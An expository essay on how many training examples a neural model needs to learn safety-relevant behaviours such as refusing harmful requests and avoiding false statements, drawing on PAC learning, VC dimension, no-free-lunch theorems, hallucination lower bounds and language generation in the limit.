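# How much data a neural model needs to learn a safety-relevant behaviour

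## What sample complexity means for a behaviour

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to perform a task to a stated standard of reliability. The concept comes from statistical learning theory, which is based on work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the early 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. It applies to any system that generalises from examples, from a spam filter to a large language model. For a language model, the task may be a behaviour that safety depends on, such as refusing harmful requests, not inventing facts, or not sabotaging its operators. A developer can train the model on only a finite number of examples, and it will later receive prompts that nobody thought to include.

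For the same behaviour and a target of 99% accuracy, the standard sample complexity formulas give anything from about 300 to more than 10^15 as a sufficient number of examples. Most of that spread comes from how many different functions the learner could produce and whether any of them gets every case right.

### Refusal as a learning problem

Refusing harmful requests is a convenient first case because each response either is or is not a refusal, and for most prompts it is fairly clear which it should be. *AlphaAlign* (2025), a paper on training refusals by reinforcement learning, defines the correct response as a refusal for a harmful prompt and a compliant answer for a benign one. The model therefore has to learn a function with two values, refuse and comply.

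In the usual set-up, which *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes at length, a learning problem has a target function and a probability distribution D over inputs. Here, D gives the probability of each possible prompt. The learner does not know D. It receives m prompts drawn from D, each labelled with the correct action, and returns a function that assigns an action to every possible prompt, including those not in the sample. The set of functions it could return is its hypothesis class, H. For a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one hypothesis, since the weights determine which prompts the network refuses. The error rate of a hypothesis is the probability that it takes the wrong action on a new prompt drawn from D.

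A model can satisfy that last definition without learning a rare behaviour. Suppose one prompt in 200 is harmful. A model that never refuses then has an error rate of 0.5%, which meets a target of 1%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set as an exercise a variant that avoids this, in which the learner draws harmful and harmless cases from two separate sources and must keep its error low on each. If half the training prompts come from each source, an overall error of at most 0.5% guarantees an error of at most 1% on each, so halving the permitted overall error is enough.

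The framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, after the two parts of its standard of success. "Approximately" refers to a tolerated error rate, epsilon (ε). "Probably" refers to a tolerated chance of failure, delta (δ), which allows for an unlucky draw of training data, such as one in which no prompt concerns explosives. An algorithm is a PAC learner for H if, for every choice of ε and δ, there is some number m such that, given m or more examples, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a function whose error is at most ε. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some algorithm can do this.

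The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that each training prompt is drawn independently from D, and that the prompts later used to measure the error also come from D. If a safety team writes its own training prompts instead of sampling from the traffic its model will receive, the guarantee applies to whatever mixture the team did sample from. (Another of the textbook's exercises shows that when prompts are drawn independently from several different sources, the guarantee still holds for the average of those sources.) The second, stronger assumption is realizability, which means that some hypothesis in H makes no errors under D. The simplest calculation depends on this assumption.

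### A finite list of rules

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate refusal rules, one of which is perfect, and returns any rule that makes no mistake on the training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the following argument to work out how large m must be before this is safe.

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. The learner fails only if it returns a bad rule, and it can return a bad rule only if that rule got every training example right.
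2. On a single random prompt, a bad rule gives the right action with probability less than 1 − ε.
3. The m prompts are independent, so a bad rule gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
4. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the length of the list. The probability that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
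5. Require this to be no more than δ and take logarithms:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidate rules, 1% error and 95% confidence, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 1,681, or about 1,700 examples. Requiring 1% error on harmful and harmless prompts separately, using the halving method above, raises the requirement to about 3,400 examples.

Lengthening the list from a million rules to a billion adds only about 700 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds about 1,100. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten, because the number of examples is inversely proportional to the error. A developer therefore needs far more extra data to reach a very low failure rate than to be nearly certain that the training sample was not a fluke.

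The list also has to be drawn up before anyone looks at the examples. Otherwise the count in step 4 is not valid, because it has to include every rule that the learner might have returned.

### When no rule is perfect

Realizability is unlikely to hold for refusals. A question about which cleaning products give off toxic fumes when mixed may come from a worried parent or from someone who intends harm, so two careful annotators can label it differently. Even if annotators agreed on every prompt, there might be no setting of the model's weights that reproduces all their labels.

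Agnostic PAC learning does not assume that the class contains a perfect hypothesis. It requires only that the learner's error be within ε of the error of the best hypothesis in the class. If the best available network errs on 3% of prompts and ε is 1%, the learned network is guaranteed to err on at most 4%. If every network in the class performs poorly, the result will be poor however much data there is.

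The agnostic case also needs far more examples. In the realizable case, the learner can discard a rule after a single mistake. In the agnostic case, every rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates, for example to tell a rule that errs 3% of the time from one that errs 4% of the time. Chance fluctuations in these rates shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the permitted gap takes four times as many. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε^2 examples are enough for a finite class. With the same million rules, 1% tolerance and 95% confidence, that is about 350,000 examples instead of 1,700.

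### VC dimension

Most hypothesis classes are infinite, at least in theory. Even the class of intervals on a line is infinite, where each hypothesis is defined by two endpoints and labels the points between them positive and the rest negative. Since ln|H| is then infinite, the counting argument gives no finite bound, even though intervals are easy to learn.

The remedy is to count the distinct ways in which the class can label a given set of points. For any two points on the line, some interval contains both, another only the left one, another only the right one, and another neither. Intervals can therefore produce all four labellings, which means that the class shatters the pair. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one, so intervals cannot produce all eight labellings, wherever the points lie. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the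 size of the largest set it can shatter, which is 2 for intervals. It measures how many labels the class can fit without the fit being evidence of anything. For example, some interval fits any two points however they are labelled, so a fit to two points is no evidence about the label of a third.

The VC dimension, d, takes the place of ln|H|. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled the realizable case by proving that the sample complexity is of order

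(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where "of order" means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. The lower bound was older, and its constants are explicit: for small ε and δ, no algorithm can manage with fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. Hanneke's contribution was an algorithm that reaches the same order, by training many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and taking a majority vote. A learner that returns just any one function that fits the data can do slightly worse. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, give the extra factor on d as ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 at 1% error.

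Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that sample complexity in the agnostic case is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε^2, again with matching bounds. A class therefore has finite sample complexity in this framework exactly when its VC dimension d is finite.

### A network with seven billion weights

All the usual neural network designs have finite VC dimension, and for one family it is known quite precisely. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks whose units compute piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The VC dimension of these networks grows roughly as the number of weights, W, times the number of layers, L. More precisely,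 it is at most of order W × L × log W, and some networks reach order W × L × log(W/L).

In the lower-bound proof, the network's large capacity comes from the binary digits of its weights. A weight is a real number, and its digits can store the correct labels for a whole group of inputs. The first layer selects the weight for the input's group, and the later layers extract its digits a block at a time until they reach the right one, so a network with more layers can read more digits.

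A small language model typically has seven billion weights and 32 layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d is about 2 × 10^11 for such a model, and 1% error in the realizable case requires about 2 × 10^13 labelled examples. Labelling that many at one per second would take a person about 700,000 years. The agnostic formula, which divides by ε squared, gives about 2 × 10^15 examples.

These figures are illustrative, because language models are transformers, which are not exactly piecewise-linear networks. The difference is attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has at the current position. Two results from 2026 narrow the gap. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses transformers with "hard" attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count. Their VC dimension is again about the number of weights times the number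 of layers, now multiplied by a logarithm that includes the context length. A context of 100,000 tokens increases that logarithm by only about half. The paper also covers models that write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. If the training data include the full reasoning, the formula for the number of examples needed keeps the same form, with the length of the reasoning added to the length of the prompt inside the logarithm.

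Real models use softmax attention, which spreads weight over all positions using exponentials, and the proof by Yang and colleagues does not extend to it. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with softmax attention, the VC dimension of a given architecture is finite and grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length. It also constructed transformers for which the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the length. The range between these bounds is wide, and nothing in it suggests a figure small enough to be useful in practice.

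A cruder method works for any architecture. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite and the formula for a finite list applies. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretization trick. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each allow 2^(1.12 × 10^11) settings. The natural logarithm of that number is 7.8 × 10^10, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 8 × 10^12 examples. This result has no unspecified constants, but it still assumes that one of the settings is perfect. It is also only an upper bound, and its derivation counts settings separately even when they compute the same function.

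Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that can be lower than the agnostic figure, but not for language models. It applies when a rulebook fixes one correct action for every prompt, so that the labels contain no noise, even though no setting of the weights follows the rulebook perfectly. This case fits refusals rather well. If any two hypotheses in the class disagree on at most K inputs, their learner memorises the answers it has seen and uses the best-fitting hypothesis everywhere else. The number of examples it needs grows as K^(1/3) × d^(2/3)/ε, up to logarithms, with ε no longer squared. For a language model, "always refuse" and "always comply" disagree on every prompt, so K is the number of possible prompts. With the value of d above and 1% error, the new bound is lower than the agnostic one only if K is below about 2 × 10^17, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10^20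 prompts of four tokens.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

All these results describe the worst case. PAC learning requires the algorithm to succeed for every target function in the class and every distribution of inputs, which makes the guarantee distribution-free. The sample complexity is therefore the number of examples needed for the hardest combination of function and distribution.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a standard construction of the distribution that makes learning hard. It uses d + 1 prompts that the class can shatter. One of them has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. Because the class can label these d rare prompts in every possible way, the learner can't infer the correct action on one from the correct actions on the others, and it can only guess on those missing from the training data. To bring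 its total error down to ε, it has to be right on three quarters of the rare prompts. Guessing is right half the time, so it must have seen about half of them. At 1% error, only one training example in 25 falls on a rare prompt, so seeing d/2 of them takes at least 12.5 × d examples. With d at 2 × 10^11, that is at least 2.5 × 10^12 examples.

Real requests are very different, because the right answer to one request for a nerve-agent recipe is excellent evidence about the right answer to the next. Hanneke and Xu call the framework too pessimistic to explain how machine learning performs in practice, because real data are rarely worst-case. The online essay *VC Theory Overview* notes that the bound gets worse with every added parameter, while in practice larger networks tend to generalise better. The theorems still hold for neural networks. According to the essay, a network can represent some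 functions that it would need enormous amounts of data to learn, and the bound has to cover those as well as the ones people care about.

In discussions of safety, by contrast, "worst case" usually means the single prompt on which a trained model does worst. PAC guarantees do not address that case, because their error rate is an average over prompts from D. A prompt that makes up one billionth of the traffic adds at most 10^−9 to that average, even if the model gets it wrong every time. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of two models trained to imitate human drivers. One may have the lower average loss because it predicts ordinary trajectories on a wide road slightly better, yet be far more likely to crash when it meets a rare hazard.

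A bound of ε on the average error rules out errors on every prompt that matters only if ε is smaller than the probability of the rarest one. If that prompt has a probability of one in a billion, even the list of a million rules needs 1.7 × 10^10 examples, compared with 1,700 before. For a prompt with zero probability under D, such as a string of characters that only an attacker would write, no number of examples from D can rule out an error.

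The figure of 2 × 10^13 is too high for ordinary data, because it allows for distributions that never occur, but too low to protect against a determined adversary, because it allows errors on any 1% of prompts.

### Learning, recovering and testing

The formulas describe a learner that starts with every hypothesis in the class still possible and learns only from the labelled examples. This rarely describes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model has already been trained on a great deal of text, including text in which people decline to help with crimes. It may well distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally and only need to learn to act on the difference.

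Training then recovers a behaviour from what the model already contains, and the relevant class is the set of changes that fine-tuning is likely to make. If those changes have short descriptions, the class is small. A 20-bit description picks out one of about a million possibilities, so the earlier figure of 1,700 examples for a list of a million rules applies here too. This figure does not count the text used in earlier training, without which the list would be longer. A few hundred examples can therefore change a model's refusals without contradicting the theorem that gave 2 × 10^13. Those examples cover only the last step from a particular starting point, and a model without the same background could need far more.

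Testing for a behaviour takes even less data and requires no theory of the model. After training there is one fixed function to examine, so |H| is 1, ln|H| is zero, and the formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/ε. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 300 prompts. If a model's true error rate is above 1%, the chance that it handles 300 independent prompts without a mistake is below 5%, however many weights it has. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely on the same fact in their tests for whether a model meets a whole population of requirements, each with its own loss and its own distribution of cases. Their guarantees hold for hypothesis classes of any complexity, provided the model is fixed before the evaluation data arrive. A developer who uses the results to adjust the model, or to choose between versions of it, has to test again on fresh prompts or account for the selection in the analysis.

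## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Every PAC guarantee depends on some limit on what the learner might have to learn, such as a finite list of rules or a class with finite VC dimension. The no-free-lunch theorems cover the case with no limit, where any assignment of labels to inputs could be correct. Examples then carry no information about inputs outside the sample, so no learning algorithm has a general guarantee. The theorems matter less for behaviours that follow a pattern, because real learners and real tasks are both far from the average over all possibilities. They are a real limit for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays.

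### Two forms of the theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. It takes a learner's accuracy on inputs missing from the training data and averages it over all possible target functions, weighted equally. On tasks with two possible answers, every learner's average is then exactly 50% (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). A large neural network and a program that always predicts the opposite of the network therefore both do no better on average than random guessing.

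The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David has a version of the theorem without the averaging. For any learner trained on fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of inputs, and a function that labels all of them correctly, for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This error is measured over all inputs, including those the learner has seen.

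The proof uses coin flips.

1. Choose 2m inputs, give them equal probability, and flip a fair coin to label each one.
2. The learner receives m examples, so at least m of the 2m inputs are missing from its sample.
3. The flips are independent, so the labels in the sample are no guide to the missing ones. Whatever the learner predicts for a missing input, it is wrong with probability 1/2.
4. The missing inputs make up at least half of the distribution, so the learner's expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
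5. This figure is an average over all 2^(2m) ways the coins could fall. At least one labelling must therefore give the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more. Fix that labelling as the target function.
6. Let q be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. Since the error can never exceed 1, its expected value is at most q + (1 − q)/8. That value is at least 1/4, so q is at least 1/7.

The argument understates the learner's error, because random draws repeat some inputs. For large m, the sample misses about 61% of the inputs, so the expected error is about 30%.

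The class of all functions can shatter any set of inputs, so the no-free-lunch theorem is the most extreme case of the lower bound from VC dimension. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. A learner that had to allow for every possible refusal policy on those prompts would need at least 5 × 10^49 examples before the theorem no longer applied.

### What the theorems leave open

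In the textbook version, the distribution on which a learner fails depends on the learner. Another algorithm can succeed on that distribution, even if only by returning the correct labelling whatever data it receives. The theorem therefore rules out a single learner that succeeds on every task, but it does not show that any particular task, such as refusing to help with weapons, is impossible to learn.

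Treating outcomes as coin flips is also a very strong assumption. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under a uniform distribution over binary sequences, the next element is as likely to be 0 as 1, though any sensible forecaster would strongly expect another 1.

The theorems imply that a learning guarantee needs some assumption about the target. One can restrict the hypothesis class, or keep a large class and rely on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its preferences among functions that fit the training data equally well. For example, suppose a model's training data contain many requests for weapons, all refused, and none in Welsh. The rules "refuse requests for weapons" and "refuse requests for weapons unless they are in Welsh" fit these data equally well. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, and adding more data without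 any Welsh would not help.

The no-free-lunch theorems, like PAC guarantees, do not cover the case where a trained model fails on one hostile prompt. Goldblum and colleagues treat that case as a separate problem.

### Counting safe policies

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that machine learning cannot produce safe AI, and part of the argument has the same structure as a no-free-lunch theorem. A policy here is a function that gives a yes-or-no output for every input. If inputs are m bits long, there are 2^m inputs and 2^(2^m) policies. Yao assumes that exactly one policy is perfectly safe, so for ten-bit inputs the safe fraction is about 1 in 10^308.

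The assumption that only one policy is safe is doubtful, since many prompts have more than one acceptable response. If either output were acceptable on 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs, there would be 2^1000 safe policies, and the fraction of policies that are safe would rise to about 1 in 17 million. Safe policies would still be rare, and with longer inputs the fraction could become minute again. A more serious problem with this count is that it applies equally to every specific behaviour, including ones that are easy to learn.

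For example, the task might be to treat the ten bits as two five-bit numbers and decide whether the first is larger. Only one of the 2^1024 functions is right on every input, yet a single artificial neuron can compute it by weighting each bit suitably and checking whether the sum is positive. The class of all such neurons has a VC dimension of only 11, so a learner restricted to that class can learn the comparison from a modest number of examples. How hard a function is to learn therefore depends on which functions the learner considers and which it prefers, not on how rare the function is among all functions.

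Yao also states the argument in words as an "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule, but to teach a rule they need a comprehensive set of examples, which they could produce only if they already had the complete rule. This holds if a learner never generalises beyond its examples, which is the coin-flip assumption again. Spam filters are a counterexample, because they catch new spam messages even though nobody can list every one.

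A separate theorem in the paper is about a network's weights instead of its input-output behaviour. Yao states that, for networks of ReLU units, the weight settings that are safe by a margin of at least ε have measure zero, so a random choice of weights would hit one with probability zero. To prove this, Yao takes a safe setting and claims that some arbitrarily small change to the weights will push the margin below ε.

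That step fails when the margin is strictly greater than ε. The proof treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so a small enough change to the weights leaves it above ε. Each such setting of the weights is therefore surrounded by a small ball of other safe settings, and a ball has positive volume. For instance, a network that refuses everything by a wide margin still refuses everything after a slight adjustment. The paper also claims that training paths almost never reach a safe policy and that no finite dataset can make the expected risk zero. These two results also fail as they stand, because both assume that the safe set has measure zero or is even thinner.

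In Yao's own simulation, safe policies were rare but did exist. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. If safe policies had measure zero, the sample would be expected to contain none. Linear policies are simpler than the networks in the theorem, but Yao presents the simulation as support for it. Training is not random search, but even random search would find a safe policy in this experiment about once in every 270 tries.

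One of Yao's statistical claims is sound. A learner that samples cases at random needs about a million of them to observe an event that happens once in a million cases. Developers can reduce the number needed by writing examples of the rare dangers they can think of.

### Why learners do better than chance

Goldblum and colleagues explain the gap between the theorems and practice using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given piece of data. A list of a million 1s has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

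Nearly all possible data, like the coin flips, can barely be compressed. There are far fewer short programs than long bit strings, so at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A uniform average over all target functions therefore mostly covers functions with almost no structure.

Goldblum and colleagues turned this into their own no-free-lunch theorem. Their proof treats a classifier as a tool for compression. If a classifier predicts labels well, someone with the classifier and the inputs needs only a few extra bits to reconstruct the labels. The full description of the labels is then as long as the classifier plus those extra bits. Random labels can't be compressed, so a classifier can do better than guessing on them only by storing some of them in its own description. Given a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe can reduce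 the average prediction loss by at most about 10% compared with guessing. As the dataset grows and the classifier stays the same size, this advantage approaches zero.

Real data are much more structured than the theorems assume. Using a standard compression program, Goldblum and colleagues reduced a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they randomly shuffled the data first, the same method reduced it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving had come from the structure of the text. They also found that labels for images and for tabular data on a range of subjects are compressible.

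Structure in the data helps only if the learner is biased towards finding it, so the researchers also tested whether language models give simple sequences a higher probability. They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences generated from short formulas containing addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula for it. The average probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

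GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from the large amount of structured text in its training data. To check, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, with random weights and no training. They generated a million sequences of ten binary tokens, drawing new random weights for each sequence. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so a run of ten identical tokens has complexity 1 and an alternating sequence has complexity 2. The untrained models also produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained GPT-2 models had an even stronger preference for simple sequences.

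The untrained models could also predict the next token better than chance when the sequence was simple. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which implies that accuracy averaged over all 1,024 sequences is 50%. Above-chance accuracy on the few simple sequences must be offset by below-chance accuracy on the many complex ones, but this matters little if the learner rarely encounters complex sequences.

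The test of untrained models covers only repetition. A tendency to repeat tokens does not establish a general preference for short programs, and transformers fail to implement some short programs at all. Goldblum and colleagues cite findings that transformers fail on simple problems with recursive structure, and note that a transformer does limited computation per input. Still, the experiments show that the functions neural networks compute are distributed very unevenly even before training, which is enough to undermine any argument that treats all functions as equally likely.

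### Simple rules and safe rules

For a learner that prefers short rules, the amount of data needed depends on the length of the correct rule rather than on the size of the whole class. The formula for a finite list, which gave 1,700 examples for a 20-bit description, gives about 70,000 for a rule of 1,000 bits. Some calculated bounds for language models use description length in the same way.

A bias towards simple rules helps with safety only if the safe rule is short, and several unsafe rules are shorter. "Always comply" is about as simple as a rule can be. "Refuse any prompt that contains the word 'bomb'" is longer, but still much simpler than a rule about harm. A learner that favours simplicity will learn the keyword rule if it fits the training data. It would then refuse a harmless question about bath bombs but explain how to make a nerve agent.

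To keep the model from learning the keyword rule instead of the intended one, the developer can include examples on which the two rules give different answers, such as harmless prompts with the keyword and harmful ones without it. Random sampling supplies these only if they are common, and the PAC standard tolerates errors on rare ones. A bias towards simplicity reduces the total number of examples needed, but the developer still has to include these cases.

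Which rule counts as simple also depends on the learner. "Refuse if harmful" is a very short program in a language that has a word for "harmful", but in a language without one, the program must also define harm, which makes it long. The intended rule may therefore be short for a model that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and long for an untrained model.

Yao argues that real safety rules are an exception to all this, because they include large numbers of arbitrary items, such as statutes and cultural taboos, that no short program can reproduce. Yao concludes that the rules are too big for any feasible network to store, but doesn't estimate their size. A million pages of plain text with 3,000 characters each take up about 3 gigabytes before compression, while seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 gigabytes. The weights also have to hold everything else the model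 knows, so the rules might still not fit, but Yao's conclusion needs an estimate of their size to support it. The argument about arbitrariness is stronger, because if a taboo has no connection with any other rule, a learner can find out about it only from an example or a description of it.

### Facts without a pattern

Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, because knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. The coin-flip proof is therefore a fair description of the problem. This puts a lower limit on how often a language model makes false statements, at least before any training aimed at preventing them.

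Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived such a limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their idealised model favours the learner by assuming that each training document states at most one fact, every statement is true, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The limit depends on the probability that a new document would state a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that it can be estimated by the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once.

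The share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the collection is a good estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. The documents are in random order, so any of them could have come last, and the last document added a new fact exactly when no other document contains that fact.

Suppose the share is 30%. The rest of the argument then has three steps.

1. About 30% of new text of this kind would state facts that the model has never seen.
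2. A model that predicts text accurately has to allow for this, so it gives about 30% of its probability to statements absent from its training data.
3. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 30% therefore goes to false statements, and when the model generates text, it produces them at about that rate.

Step 2 depends on calibration. In a calibrated model, the statements that the model generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in real text. Step 3 depends on an assumption that Kalai and Vempala call regularity, by which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With n documents, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

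false statement rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√n

Suppose 100 million documents state who ate what for lunch, where and when. Half of them contain facts that appear only once, there are a million possible false statements for every true one, and the model's miscalibration is 5%. The last two terms are then 0.03% and 0.07%, so at least 44.9% of the model's statements about lunches will be false.

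For birthdays, this version of the bound is vacuous. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82%, which exceeds any realistic share of facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala also have a variant with weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that it becomes vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of unseen statements to true ones.

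Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a bound that does apply to birthdays and allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. They compared generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, less a correction for miscalibration. If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, a judge can only guess whether a date is right, so its error rate is 1/2 and the model's rate of false statements is close to 1.

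For questions with a single correct answer chosen at random, the resulting bound for N training examples is

error rate ≥ share of examples seen once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

again with 99% probability. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday is given only once. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5%, and the third is 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore gets at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong, if people ask about the same individuals in the same proportions as the corpus. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to the limit, in this case no more than 20.1%.

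In the proof of this result, the errors come from facts the model has never seen. The facts it has seen once serve only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. A model could correctly recite every fact it has seen once and still have an error rate of 18%.

The amount of data needed is correspondingly large. If ten million people were equally likely to come up, a corpus of ten million birthday statements would leave out about 37% of those people. Reducing that share to 1% would take about 46 million statements, and doubling the number of people would double the number of statements needed. Real corpora of the same size leave out more, since a few people appear constantly and most hardly at all. Kalai and Vempala observe that under power-law distributions, which are common in language, a constant share of items often appears exactly once however large the dataset becomes.

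The limit does not apply to facts with a pattern. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from the rules of arithmetic without having seen it. The limit also does not explain why models invent titles of books and articles, since most real titles appear many times in the training data. Both kinds of error must have other causes, such as a model that is too small or too poorly trained, and better methods could in principle remove them.

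### What abstaining changes

A model can decline to state a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator would never make anything up if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The lower limit does not apply to such a system because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Ordinary text rarely contains "I don't know" where a date belongs. Initial training on predicting text pushes a model towards calibration, but later training need not. The lower limit therefore applies to base models, which have had only the initial training.

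Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because of the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions on a test of people's birthdays. If it abstains on the other 20, it scores 80. If it guesses, its expected score rises by only 20/365 of a point, to about 80.05, and it makes about 20 false statements.

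"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question include a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The model that abstains still scores 80, while the one that guesses has an expected score of about −99.5. The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

Abstaining also changes what the model has to learn. A model must learn ten million separate facts to give the birthdays of ten million people, but only one rule to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer. It can learn that rule from far fewer examples if it has some internal signal of which facts it has learned. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected a model's false statements from its internal activations, from its token probabilities or by asking it further questions. Where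 such a signal exists, the no-free-lunch argument limits how many facts a model can learn, but not how quickly it can learn to stop making up answers.

### Generating valid text from valid examples

The bounds on false statements apply to models that reproduce the full distribution of their training text. A less demanding goal is for a model to generate only valid statements, even if it omits many of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that this is possible under very weak assumptions.

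In their framework, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The list of candidate languages may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner has to produce a new string that belongs to the language. The adversary never shows the learner an invalid string or tells it whether its own outputs were valid.

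Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that, for most interesting lists of languages, no learner can reliably work out which one the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can still generate from the right language for every countable list. After some finite number of examples, all of its outputs are valid.

For example, the list might contain two languages, one with all strings and the other with only strings of even length. If the adversary keeps revealing strings of even length, the learner can never be sure which language it is dealing with. It can still produce valid new strings, because every string of even length is in both languages.

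The theorem gives no bound on when the errors will stop if the list is infinite. A fixed number of examples is enough for a finite list, but that number can be enormous even when the list has only two entries. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) describes two languages that share only n strings. The adversary can reveal those n strings first, wait for the learner to choose a string outside the overlap, and then declare that the correct language is the one without that string. If the languages share a billion strings, the learner may still make an error after a billion examples. The PAC formula for a list of two rules gives only about 370 examples at 1% error and 95% confidence, because it assumes random draws and tolerates a few errors.

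The total number of errors is much easier to control. For a finite list, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most log2 of the number of languages, rounded down, which is 19 for a list of a million. It works by weighted voting:

1. Every language starts with a weight of 1. The learner outputs the unseen string with the greatest total weight of languages behind it.
2. The adversary reveals a string. Languages that do not contain it drop to zero weight.
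3. If a surviving language does not contain the learner's output, its weight doubles.

The learner's output had at least as much weight behind it as the revealed string did, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The total therefore never rises above its starting value, the number of languages. The true language's weight doubles with every error and can't exceed the total, so the number of errors is at most log2 of the number of languages.

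For an infinite list of languages, the number of errors can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the true language's position on the list. However, a learner that achieves this rate loses the best known guarantees on when the last error occurs.

### Breadth and labelled errors

A learner can satisfy Kleinberg and Mullainathan's requirement by producing only a narrow part of the language. Their algorithm tends to do this because it restricts its output to smaller and smaller sets of strings to avoid producing strings outside the language. A chatbot that did the same would give correct answers on very few subjects.

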